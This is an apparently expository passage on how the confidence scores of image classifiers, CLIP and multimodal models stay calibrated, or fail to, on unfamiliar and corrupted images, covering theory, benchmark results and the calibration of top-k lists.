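Hein and colleagues proved that for a common type of network, confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction away from the data. The proof concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. It has four steps:

1. Each unit is either on or off. As long as the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the whole network amounts to one linear formula, logits = Vx + a, where x is the list of pixel values.
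2. These patterns divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, each with its own V and a. The regions are convex, so a straight line between two points in a region never leaves it.
3. Take any image and multiply all its pixel values by a growing number α. This traces a straight line outwards. The line can't leave a convex region and come back, and there are only finitely many regions, so it must eventually enter one and stay there.
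4. In that last region, the logit of class c is α(v_c · x) + a_c, where v_c is the row of V for that class. The class with the steepest slope pulls ahead, its lead grows in proportion to α, and softmax brings its score as close to 1 as one likes.

Suppose the logits of three classes in the last region are 0.3α, 0.2α + 1 and 0. At α = 10, the first two classes tie at 49% each. The first class's probability then rises to 73% at α = 20, 98% at α = 50 and 99.99% at α = 100. Only the picture's brightness changes. Dividing the logits by a temperature only delays the rise. The proof's one exception is a region where two classes have identical slopes, which Hein and colleagues think hardly ever happens in a trained network.

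This behaviour depends on the network's units as well as on softmax. Hein and colleagues also analyse radial basis function networks, whose units respond to how close an input is to stored training examples. Far from all the examples, every unit's output falls to zero and the scores become equal. A ReLU instead measures how far an input lies along some direction, so its output keeps rising as the input moves further that way.

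Many newer networks replace ReLU with smoother functions such as GELU, but this doesn't remove the problem. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted 15 small GELU networks to a parabola, and the outputs of 14 kept growing in both directions outside the training range. Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard average and spread, makes more of a difference. Vision transformers, a common type of modern image network, use it throughout. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that in very wide networks a single such layer keeps the expected output within a fixed bound at any distance from the data. The proof covers networks that predict quantities, but bounded logits would also block the fourth step above. Confidence could still be high, because a finite bound can allow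 a lead as large as 14.4, and the bound in the proof grows with the number of training examples.

The stronger objection to applying the theorem is that pixel values are bounded, since a photograph can't be brighter than white. This means α can't grow forever, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. They measured how much they had to multiply images of random noise for confidence to reach 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. They then forced the pixel values back into the valid range, and in every network at least 98.7% of the images still had a confidence above 95%.

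Valid images can therefore produce extreme confidence, but these images are very strange. After multiplication by 8, about seven-eighths of the values in a noise image exceed the maximum, so the result is mostly white with scattered specks. Pearce and colleagues argue that diagrams with only two inputs misrepresent the problem. The obvious way to get far from the data in such a diagram is to make the numbers larger, but an unfamiliar photograph has ordinary pixel values in an unusual arrangement.

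For ordinary images, confidence also doesn't simply rise as the images become less like the training data. Hein and colleagues' digit network had an average confidence of 0.821 on handwritten letters, which look the most like digits because they consist of the same kinds of strokes. Its average confidence was 0.654 on pictures of clothing and 0.492 on grey photographs of animals and vehicles.

### Familiar parts in an unfamiliar picture

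Ordinary training teaches a classifier features that separate its classes from one another, but does not reward it for learning what separates those classes from everything else. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that distinguishes cats from dogs. If an aeroplane has a feature that is typical of cats and rare in dogs, the network may confidently classify it as a cat.

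Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, showed the effect by giving ResNet-50 a close-up of elephant skin with no outline of an animal. Its top three predictions were Indian elephant at 81.4%, indri (a lemur) at 10.3% and black swan at 8.2%. The top score was almost as high as the one for the whole elephant in the Keras example. When they transferred the skin texture onto a photograph of a cat, the network predicted the same three classes in the same order, at 63.9%, 26.4% and 9.6%. This left about 0.1% for the other 997 classes, including every kind of cat.

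Across many such composites, when ResNet-50 chose either the shape or the texture category, it chose texture 77.9% of the time, whereas people chose shape 95.9% of the time. This result led to a widespread view that convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 recognise objects mainly by texture.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute that view in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the "textures" in the composites also contained fragments of shape and covered the background as well as the object. They removed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, and 83% when they cut the picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. With a 6-by-6 grid, which breaks up small parts such as eyes and paws, it kept only 28%. They conclude that the network relies mostly on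 local shape.

Their shuffling test also reflects confidence, because they counted an answer as correct only if the category's total score was above 0.5. ResNet-50 therefore often remained fairly confident about an object in nine jumbled pieces. The figure is somewhat inflated, as most of the pictures were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with particularly high confidence. But the network can find a decisive feature, whether skin texture or the shape of an ear, in a picture that as a whole resembles nothing in the training data. Background features can also make it confident. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observe that unfamiliar images often share background regions with training images, and reduced overconfidence by training networks to give those regions weaker features.

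Pearce and colleagues estimated how much such overlap matters compared with extrapolation. They trained networks on one of five image collections and used the other four as unfamiliar images. The networks' scores were more uncertain for an unfamiliar image than for a familiar one 88.4% of the time, where chance would be 50%. A method that instead checked whether the features lay near those of training images ranked such pairs correctly 92.6% of the time. The researchers attribute the difference of 4.2 points mainly to extrapolation, in which the features look new but softmax still gives a confident score. They attribute the 7.4 points between 92.6% and a perfect result to overlap, in which the features look familiar. That figure probably overstates the effect of overlap, because it also includes any errors caused by weaknesses in the comparison method.

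Both problems almost disappeared when they started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet. However, the collections in that test included satellite images, pets and flowers, which are easy to tell apart. Li and colleagues tested four ImageNet networks, two of them vision transformers, on harder cases. They trained a simple classifier on the networks' features, using images labelled as familiar or unfamiliar, and it still couldn't fully separate the two groups. Larger and newer networks may therefore reduce the overlap between the features of familiar and unfamiliar images without eliminating it.

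Even if an unfamiliar image produces unusual features, the scores may not reflect it. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so its features can change in more than a thousand independent ways without affecting any logit. *CORE* (2026) describes this as a blind spot of any method that uses only logits, and a top-k list has the same blind spot.

### Drift towards a constant guess

The mechanisms so far explain why confidence can be high on unfamiliar images, but not why it usually falls. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as images become less like the training data, a network's outputs often move towards a single fixed prediction. This prediction is close to the best guess one could make without seeing the image. For a classifier, that guess gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training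 data. With 1,000 equally common classes, a network whose outputs had reached that guess would give every label 0.1%.

They observed the trend in eight datasets, including sketches and artistic renditions of known objects shown to networks trained on ImageNet. For each test set, they trained a small classifier to tell the test images from the training images. The more easily it could tell them apart, the closer the original network's predictions generally were to the constant guess.

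The explanation again involves the length of the feature list. The features of training images point in a limited set of directions within each layer, and the weights come to respond mainly to those. The features of an unfamiliar image point partly in other directions, so each layer passes on a weaker signal, and the losses accumulate. By the end, the output depends mostly on the biases, which are the same for every image. To check this, Kang and colleagues set the signal in a late layer to zero, and the output closely matched the constant guess.

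In the table of logits above, this corresponds to moving up from 2, 1, 0 towards 0, 0, 0, while the ReLU theorem describes moving down. Other work supports this drift towards zero. *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2020) had already found that the features of unfamiliar images gather around one point. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) reports that these features lie closer to zero than those of familiar images, even after ordinary training. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that the highest logit tends to be lower on unfamiliar images in ResNet-50 and two vision transformers.

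Kang and colleagues describe two exceptions. When they altered digits to mislead a network, the features grew longer and the predictions moved away from the constant guess. The other exception was a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Blur made its predictions drift as expected, but random black and white specks made it predict higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network also fits the pattern poorly. Its average confidence on smoothed noise was 0.825, higher than on house numbers or any of the unfamiliar photographs.

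### When each behaviour appears

The two theoretical results are compatible because they concern different inputs. Hein and colleagues keep the picture fixed and let its brightness grow without limit. Kang and colleagues limit the size of the input and consider what happens if its features point in unfamiliar directions. Real photographs are much closer to the second case, so it is better to expect some drift by default. But how far an image drifts depends on which features the network detects in it.

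Pearce and colleagues offer a simplified formula that combines the two influences. It assumes K evenly spaced classes with weight lists of length 1. With L for the length of the feature list and m for the cosine of its angle to the best-matching class (1 for a perfect match):

confidence = 1 / [1 + (K − 1) × exp(−L × (m + 1/(K − 1)))]

For 1,000 classes and some invented values, this gives:

| Image | Length L | Match m | Confidence |
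|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 16 | 0.90 | 99.9% |
| Familiar pattern, but weak | 8 | 0.90 | 57% |
| Strong features in an unusual combination | 16 | 0.45 | 58% |
| Weak features in an unusual combination | 8 | 0.45 | 4% |
| Very strong features in an unusual combination | 24 | 0.45 | 98% |

An image in which the network recognises little belongs in the fourth row, where the drift is almost complete. The elephant-skin cat has strong features, so the network's confidence stays high, and an image designed to mislead the network can belong in the last row. Many unfamiliar images probably lie in between, which would explain averages like 0.75 or 0.80.

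Rocha and colleagues divide the cases differently. They expect outputs to grow without limit in networks that predict quantities from a few inputs without normalisation, and to drift towards a constant guess where there are many inputs, normalisation layers or a softmax output. Part of this is doubtful for image classifiers. A softmax output can't exceed 1, but it can get arbitrarily close, so softmax doesn't favour the constant guess. Kang and colleagues also found similar trends with and without normalisation layers. The large number of inputs and their limited range seem a more convincing reason for the drift. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves that one kind of attention model's predictions collapse to a constant if its attention spreads almost evenly over the training examples when an input is very unfamiliar. That model classifies rows of tables by comparing them with training rows,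 whereas a vision transformer compares parts of a single picture, so the proof doesn't settle the matter for images.

Even if a network's predictions drifted all the way to its constant guess, they might not be calibrated. In the earlier two-type example, the constant guess is the one-number model's list, "A 84%, B 16%", which was badly wrong in the new population. If 95% of a medical network's training scans were healthy, its constant guess for a scan it can't interpret would be "healthy, 95%".

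## How large is the failure in tests, and are newer models better?

The first large comparison came in 2019, when Ovadia and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and tested it on 80 corrupted versions of the test images. They used 16 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity, and computed the ECE for every version. The table shows how the ECE varied across the 80 versions:

| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
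|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, untreated | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

The untreated network's confidence and accuracy differed by about 10 percentage points on the median version and by more than 16 on a quarter of the versions. Temperature scaling, fitted on clean images, reduced this median gap by less than a third, while the ensemble reduced it by about two-thirds.

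An ensemble averages the scores of several networks that start from different random settings. As the experiments on underspecification showed, networks that agree on familiar images often disagree on unfamiliar ones. If one network gives "wolf" 90% and "husky" 10%, and another gives the reverse, the average is 50% for each. The ensemble's confidence therefore falls where its members disagree, and this requires no labels for the new images. Dropout works similarly with a single network, switching off random parts of it and averaging over many such runs.

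Ovadia and colleagues checked whether the ensemble did better only because it was larger. Single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated on moderately or strongly corrupted images. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger one.

The errors were larger on CIFAR-10, where the upper-quartile error was 0.288 for the untreated network, 0.180 with temperature scaling and 0.110 for the ensemble. Calibration got worse with every method as the corruption increased, and the trends were similar on ImageNet for the top five classes.

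### Newer designs held up better

These results come from convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across the image. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* extended the comparison to 180 models from 16 families, including two designs that don't depend on convolution, the vision transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer. On clean ImageNet images, both were among the most accurate and best-calibrated models. Their ECE rose as corruption became more severe, but more slowly than in the other families, with or without temperature scaling.

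Larger models tended to be slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones of the same family on clean images, but better calibrated on strongly corrupted ones. More pre-training data barely changed calibration on clean images. The researchers pre-trained one convolutional network, BiT-R50x1, on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, its ECE was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185, respectively. They concluded that architecture matters more for calibration than model size or the amount of pre-training.

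The 2021 study, which compared different networks, also found that the models best calibrated on clean images were the best calibrated on several shifted sets. Ovadia and colleagues found that good calibration on familiar images usually didn't carry over, but they compared different treatments of the same kind of network. Choosing a better-calibrated architecture may therefore help on unfamiliar images even if recalibrating a given network on clean images doesn't.

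Small differences in these rankings are somewhat unreliable because the order can change with the number of bins used to calculate ECE. The more accurate BiT networks had a higher ECE than the less accurate ones with 15 bins, but a lower ECE with 5,000. Each of the 5,000 bins contained only eight images, so chance variation in accuracy inflated the ECE, and more so for the less accurate networks. The advantage of ViT and MLP-Mixer doesn't depend on the number of bins, as it also appeared in the Brier score and the log loss.

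### A new generation with the opposite error

The 2021 results suggested that accuracy and calibration were improving together. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that this had stopped. They compared three recent networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet-50, a ViT and the Swin Transformer). On clean ImageNet images, the most striking contrast was between ConvNeXt and the ViT:

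| Network | Accuracy | ECE, untreated | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 86.2% | 0.094 | 0.016 |
| ViT | 81.8% | 0.038 | 0.021 |

ConvNeXt was more accurate but had more than twice the calibration error, and its confidence scores were too low. If all of its error was underconfidence, its average confidence was about 77%. BEiT and EVA were also underconfident. The result held with 15, 25 and 50 bins.

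Hekler and colleagues didn't test the cause, but they suggest architecture, pre-training, data augmentation and regularization as possible causes. CutMix, for example, is a data augmentation technique that pastes part of one photograph into another and divides the label between the two classes. Training often on such images should make a network less likely to give nearly all of its score to one class, which would counter the growth in logit scale that ordinary training causes.

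The team then tested the six networks on 97 shifted versions of ImageNet. Of these, 95 came from an extended ImageNet-C with 19 kinds of corruption. The other two contain natural photographs. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 newer pictures collected by following the original procedure, and ImageNet-A has 7,500 pictures that ResNet-50 had misclassified, all from known classes.

As the corruptions became more severe, all six networks became less accurate. The ECE of the older networks rose, as in earlier studies, but the ECE of the recent ones fell. On ImageNet-V2, ECE rose by between 0.016 and 0.051 in the older networks and fell by between 0.022 and 0.037 in the recent ones. On ImageNet-A, which is much harder, the older networks' calibration became much worse, while the recent networks' ECE hardly changed, with ConvNeXt's falling slightly.

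### Robustness, or two errors that cancel?

A falling ECE doesn't necessarily mean that a network's confidence responds correctly to the shift. An invented network shows why. On clean images its accuracy is 0.86 and its average confidence 0.77. As images become more corrupted, both fall, but accuracy falls faster. The middle columns show the untreated network. The last two show it after a recalibration on clean images that, for simplicity, adds 0.09 to its confidence at every severity:

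| Severity | Accuracy | Confidence, untreated | Error | Confidence, recalibrated | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.86 | 0.77 | −0.09 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.06 | 0.83 | +0.03 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.71 | −0.03 | 0.80 | +0.06 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.76 | +0.09 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.61 | +0.04 | 0.70 | +0.13 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.54 | +0.09 | 0.63 | +0.18 |

The ECE ignores the sign of the error. If it equals the size of the error in each row, the untreated network's ECE falls from 0.09 on clean images to zero at severity 3, then rises back to 0.09 at severity 5. Over that range, confidence rises by 0.18 relative to accuracy, exactly as much as in the recalibrated version, but comparing only the ECEs for clean images and severity 5 would show no change. The untreated network looks more robust only because it started out underconfident.

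Hekler and colleagues explain the falling ECE using plots of accuracy against confidence. In all six networks, shifts raised confidence relative to accuracy. The older networks went from overconfident to extremely overconfident. The recent ones became well calibrated or slightly overconfident, except for ConvNeXt, which stayed underconfident even under severe shifts.

Their recalibration results also fit this explanation. They fitted temperature scaling on a tenth of the clean validation images, which raised the recent networks' scores to correct their underconfidence. On corrupted images, that underconfidence had been offsetting the effect of the shift, and recalibration removed it. Temperature scaling increased EVA's ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5, and three other, more elaborate methods also increased it. EVA's ECE rose after recalibration even on ImageNet-V2. For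 ConvNeXt, recalibration worked well on ImageNet-V2 but made calibration worse on ImageNet-A. The correction may have overshot there, as it does at severity 2 in the table, where it turns a network's slight underconfidence into a larger overconfidence.

Cancellation probably explains only part of the recent networks' advantage. Recalibration removed their initial underconfidence, but their ECE was still lower than that of the older networks, even under severe shifts. Their confidence also drifted less relative to accuracy. So the recent networks do seem to be more robust, but their ECE before recalibration exaggerates how much.

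Some of that remaining advantage may come from higher accuracy. Average confidence can't exceed 100%, so a network that is right 60% of the time can be overconfident by at most 40 points, while one that is right 20% of the time can be overconfident by as much as 80. ImageNet-A is also an unfair test for ResNet-50, because its makers chose pictures that this type of network got wrong. The results on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-V2 are better evidence because nobody selected those images based on the mistakes of one of the models being compared.

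### Medical images

Hekler and colleagues also adapted four of the architectures to medical tasks, using breast ultrasound scans, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and retinal scans. The datasets ranged from 780 to 109,309 images. For each task, they replaced the last layer of a network pre-trained on ImageNet, trained the new layer, and then trained the whole network further.

The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than ViT and BEiT on all four tasks. These results count against the 2021 study's suggestion that designs without convolution might generally be better calibrated. Recalibration worked about as well on the skin photographs as on ImageNet, but less well on the other three collections.

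The team then corrupted the skin photographs in 15 ways, including blur, noise and problems specific to such pictures, such as black corners. This time the ECE rose with the classification error in every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE on the corrupted images.

Hekler and colleagues conclude that the recent networks' robustness on ImageNet comes from their training, especially extensive pre-training on similar images, rather than their architecture. Another possibility is that further training on medical images removed the underconfidence that had cancelled out the effect of the corruptions. Either way, a network's behaviour on ImageNet-C is a poor guide to how it will behave after someone adapts it to another task.

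### Satellite images

The largest errors in recent tests come from satellite and aerial photographs. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into features. Eight of them had learned from satellite or aerial images and seven from ordinary photographs, while the last was a simple baseline with no learned features. The team left the encoders unchanged and trained only a new final layer for each of four classification tasks. Then they added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images, each at five levels of severity. The average ECE was:

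| Test images | Satellite encoders | General encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.034 | 0.038 |
| Motion blur, severity 3 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Sensor noise, severity 3 | 0.69 | 0.43 |

On clean images, the two groups were almost equally well calibrated. Under corruption, nearly all the encoders became overconfident, and the satellite encoders had the larger average error at every severity of every corruption. Across all 16 encoders, average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% under clouds of severity 3. The average ECE there was about 0.35, nearly all of it from overconfidence, so average confidence must still have been almost 70%. Confidence fell, as the drift towards a constant guess would suggest, but much less than accuracy did.

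Calibration on clean images barely predicted which encoders would be best calibrated under clouds. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the encoders by ECE on clean images and again under clouds of severity 3, then compared the two orders with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Tau was 0.07. In the 2021 study, calibration on clean images did help to predict calibration on shifted ones. But that study covered models with very different accuracy, whereas most of these encoders were close together on clean images, so small differences decided their order.

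Swin-Tiny seems to show the same cancellation found on ImageNet. It had the highest ECE of all the encoders on clean images, 0.064, but the lowest under clouds of severity 3, 0.09. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images then raised its ECE under those clouds by 0.069. This would be expected if Swin-Tiny was underconfident on clean images, because the correction would have raised its confidence scores, making them too high under clouds.

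Yet the encoders as a whole behaved very differently from the recent networks on ImageNet, and even a ConvNeXt encoder reached an ECE of 0.26 under clouds of severity 3. A likely reason is the new final layer, which learned from clean images with the ordinary log loss and so wouldn't have the lower confidence of a classifier trained throughout with mixed labels. The two ConvNeXt networks also differed in size and pre-training, so this comparison can't show whether the final layer is the cause.

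To find out why the satellite encoders did worse, Lehmann and colleagues examined how corruption changed each encoder's features. The satellite encoders' features changed less than the general encoders' did, but their accuracy fell just as much. If the features hardly change, the final layer's confidence is unlikely to fall much. About 14% of the satellite encoders' predictions were wrong with a confidence above 90% despite a large change in features, compared with 6% for the general encoders. But the evidence is only correlational, and one satellite encoder, Panopticon, had stable features and was the least overconfident of all by this measure.

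The usual remedies did little. Under clouds of severity 3, the satellite encoders' average ECE was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. Ensembles helped only partly, perhaps because each consisted of five final layers that used the same frozen features. Ovadia and colleagues instead combined separately trained networks, which could learn different features. Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can estimate the uncertainty of its own predictions, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the ECE on clean images.

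These corruptions are artificial, and some are extreme. At the highest severity, cloud covers the whole image and may hide the evidence that even a perfect classifier would need. Low accuracy is understandable in that case, but the classifier's confidence should fall too. Lehmann and colleagues found no measure of calibration in any of the 152 papers they checked on satellite models, so people choosing such encoders would seldom know about the problem.

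### Models that match pictures with words

The classifiers discussed so far have a fixed set of classes. CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, can instead choose among any names the user supplies. *Revisiting Confidence Calibration for Misclassification Detection in VLMs* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how CLIP calculates a score. One network turns the picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a phrase such as "a photo of a wolf". CLIP calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists, multiplies it by a fixed constant, usually 100, and applies softmax to the results for all the names.

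Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.30 to "wolf", 0.28 to "husky" and 0.27 to "coyote":

| Name | Similarity | Score with a factor of 100 | Score with no factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 0.30 | 84.4% | 33.9% |
| Husky | 0.28 | 11.4% | 33.2% |
| Coyote | 0.27 | 4.2% | 32.9% |

The percentages therefore depend heavily on the constant. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* that CLIP's raw similarities are nearly equal across all classes, even when the first guess is right. The percentages also depend on the user's list of names. If the user adds "jackal" and its similarity is also 0.30, the score for "wolf" falls from 84% to 46% for the same picture and model.

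With the usual constant, CLIP does fairly well. The 2021 study found it well calibrated on ImageNet for its level of accuracy, although it hadn't trained on ImageNet's labels. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 74.3% and an average ECE of 0.044 for unmodified CLIP on classes from ten specialised collections. The ECE was 0.018 for pictures of food and 0.091 for satellite images. It is hard to say how unfamiliar these pictures were to CLIP, because its training data came from the web and could have contained many similar ones.

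The same temperature doesn't suit every model of this type. *Language as a Label* (2025) tested such models on photographs of people in everyday postures and found that SigLIP had flatter scores and, with one shared temperature, was less well calibrated than OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP 2. SigLIP was trained to score each picture-phrase pair separately, while training for the other two made phrases compete.

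Attempts to make CLIP more accurate on unfamiliar images can also damage its percentages. Test-time adaptation adjusts a model to the new images while it is in use, without labels. It may tune the wording of the prompt for each picture, for example, or store the features of earlier pictures that seemed easy. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, applied four such methods to CLIP on ImageNet-A. They then looked only at the pictures for which the first guess stayed the same:

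| Method | Pictures with the same first guess | Rise in confidence (points) | Rise in ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDA | 89.9% | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| TPT | 82.9% | 12.9 | 10.5 |
| DPE | 61.2% | 29.5 | 19.2 |
| TPS | 65.9% | 29.7 | 20.3 |

The guesses on these pictures were the same as before, so accuracy couldn't change and the higher confidence was unjustified. With TDA, almost all of the large increase in confidence added to the calibration error. Jiang and colleagues reduced the damage by raising the temperature for each affected picture until its scores were as spread out as they had been before the adaptation. At best, this restores CLIP's original level of uncertainty, which may itself be wrong.

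### Models that state a percentage

General multimodal models accept pictures and text and reply in words, so a user can show one a photograph, ask what it contains and ask for its confidence as a percentage. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of confidence in such a reply. Suppose the possible answers are labelled A to D. The model calculates a probability for each letter before it writes one, and softmax can turn these into scores, as in an ordinary classifier. The model can also write a percentage for each option in its reply. Across six sets of questions about pictures, the two measures often differed, and a model could write a high percentage for an answer to which it had given a low probability.

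The stated percentages can be very inaccurate. In *VL-Calibration*, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) tested two sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open model, on 13 sets of questions about pictures. The smaller version answered 51.6% of the questions correctly and had an average ECE of 0.421. The larger one answered 61.0% correctly and had an average ECE of 0.401. These ECEs are about four times the median that Ovadia and colleagues measured for ResNet-50 on corrupted images.

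However, many of the questions required mathematics as well as recognition. The two models had an ECE of 0.773 and 0.734 on Geo3K, a set of geometry problems, but 0.022 and 0.057 on A-OKVQA, which asks about everyday photographs. It is therefore doubtful that the averages are a good guide to calibration in naming objects. The larger model was not reliably better calibrated. On CLEVR, which asks about simple geometric shapes, both models answered more than 90% of the questions correctly, but the ECE was 0.025 for the smaller model and 0.332 for the larger.

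Training can improve such percentages considerably. Xiao and colleagues trained the models to output separate percentages for perception and reasoning, and rewarded them for correct answers and for an overall confidence that matched the result. The average ECE fell to 0.098 for the smaller model and 0.071 for the larger one, and accuracy rose. The improvement extended to question sets that weren't in the training data.

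*ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports a smoothed version of the ECE for the stronger commercial models on questions with four possible answers, though the task was not naming objects in pictures. Claude Opus 4.6 had an error of 0.059. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave the most correct answers, 82.7%, but had a larger error of 0.115. The confidence percentages from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, had little connection with its accuracy. As with ConvNeXt, high accuracy in these models doesn't guarantee good calibration.

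None of these three studies measures how a model's stated percentages change when the same object is shown in a clear photograph and then in a corrupted one, as ImageNet-C does for classifiers. They also don't show what happens when none of the offered names is right. Stated percentages may have an advantage there, because Dang and colleagues point out that they don't have to sum to 1. A model can therefore give every option a low percentage, which softmax makes impossible when there are only a few classes. But their questions always included a correct option, so the study doesn't show whether models would do this for an object that isn't on the list.

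## What happens to the guesses below the first?

Studies of calibration on unfamiliar images almost always test only the first guess. A user shown five guesses also reads the other four percentages, which may matter most when the first guess is clearly wrong.

For images of known classes, the accuracies at all 1,000 ranks sum to 1, and so do the scores. If the first guess's average score exceeds its accuracy, the combined score of the lower guesses must therefore fall short of their combined accuracy by the same amount. When Ovadia and colleagues tested an untreated ResNet-50 on corrupted images, its median expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.102. If all of that was overconfidence, the combined accuracy of the other 999 guesses was about ten percentage points higher than their combined score.

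If those ten points belong to the second and third guesses, the total confidence of a top-5 list is right, and only its division among the guesses is wrong. If they belong to guesses far down the ranking, the true label is missing from the list much more often than one would expect from the total.

### How often the label is still on the list

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, measured inclusion rates for a Wide ResNet, a ResNet with more channels in each layer, before using it in an experiment with people. They tried 15 corruptions of ImageNet pictures and chose the five that reduced accuracy most, which they applied at maximum severity. The table shows these five, with clean and foggy images for comparison. The last two columns follow from the other figures:

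| Images | First guess right | Label in the top 10 | Label at ranks 2 to 10 | Label not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Fog | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Defocus blur | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Snow | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Frost | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Zoom blur | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Glass blur | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.45 |

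The nine lower guesses contained the true label for 26% to 29% of the corrupted images, compared with 16% of clean ones. But the first guess was also wrong much more often on corrupted images. When it was wrong, the lower guesses included the label almost nine times out of ten on clean images, but only 47% of the time under frost and 37% under glass blur. Even then, the list was much better than chance, since ten classes picked at random would include the label only 1% of the time.

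These figures show that the label drops off the list, but showing that the percentages are wrong requires comparing the figures with the scores. If the ten scores under frost added up to 0.70 on average, the total would have fallen exactly as far as the inclusion rate. If they added up to 0.90, the list would overstate its inclusion rate by 20 points. Zhang and colleagues describe the network as well calibrated on clean images, but the figures they give with that description, its accuracy and inclusion rate, can't establish calibration.

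A mismatch between the averages would prove that the list is miscalibrated, but a match could come from opposite errors canceling out. The ten scores add up to at least as much as the first one, so if the average confidence under frost were above 0.70, that alone would show that the total is too high.

### The second guess on familiar images

Gupta and colleagues are among the few who have measured the second guess separately, though only on in-distribution images. For their bin-free measure, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) error, they sort the images by score and keep two running totals, one of the scores and one of the correct guesses. The KS error is the largest gap between the totals, divided by the number of images. If the scores are too high throughout, or too low throughout, it equals the average difference between score and accuracy. In percentage points, the errors before and after temperature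 scaling were:

| Score tested | ResNet-152 on ImageNet, before | After | ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 6.5 | 0.8 | 18.5 | 1.5 |
| Second guess | 1.8 | 1.2 | 4.7 | 1.4 |
| First two together | 4.9 | 1.2 | 14.3 | 0.9 |

The second guess looks much better calibrated than the first, but its scores are also much smaller, so there is less room for error. The three rows together also reveal the direction of the error. On ImageNet, the first score was about 6.5 points too high and the first two together only 4.9 points too high, so the second must have been about 1.7 points too low. That is close to the 1.8 in the table. (A caption in the paper describes the second scores of another network as too high, but that network's errors also only fit together if they were too low.)

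The second guess accounts for only about a quarter of the 6.5 points missing below the first. The other 4.9 points are missing from the third and later guesses. The pattern is similar on CIFAR-100, where about 14 of the 18.5 missing points are below the second guess.

Gupta and colleagues didn't think it worthwhile to compare methods on the third guess and below, because for most images those scores, and the calibration error at each rank, are very close to zero. But many small errors in the same direction add up, and their figures for the first two guesses show by how much. The argument is weaker still on corrupted images, where the correct label is more often among the lower guesses. If the scores there stayed close to zero, they would be far too low.

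### One temperature for every rank

Temperature scaling keeps the logits in order, so the list contains the same classes in the same order at any temperature, and its inclusion rate can't change. *Classification Under Ambiguity* (2021) makes this point about top-k error in general. A better temperature could make the Wide ResNet's percentages under glass blur better calibrated, but the correct label would still be missing from 45% of its lists.

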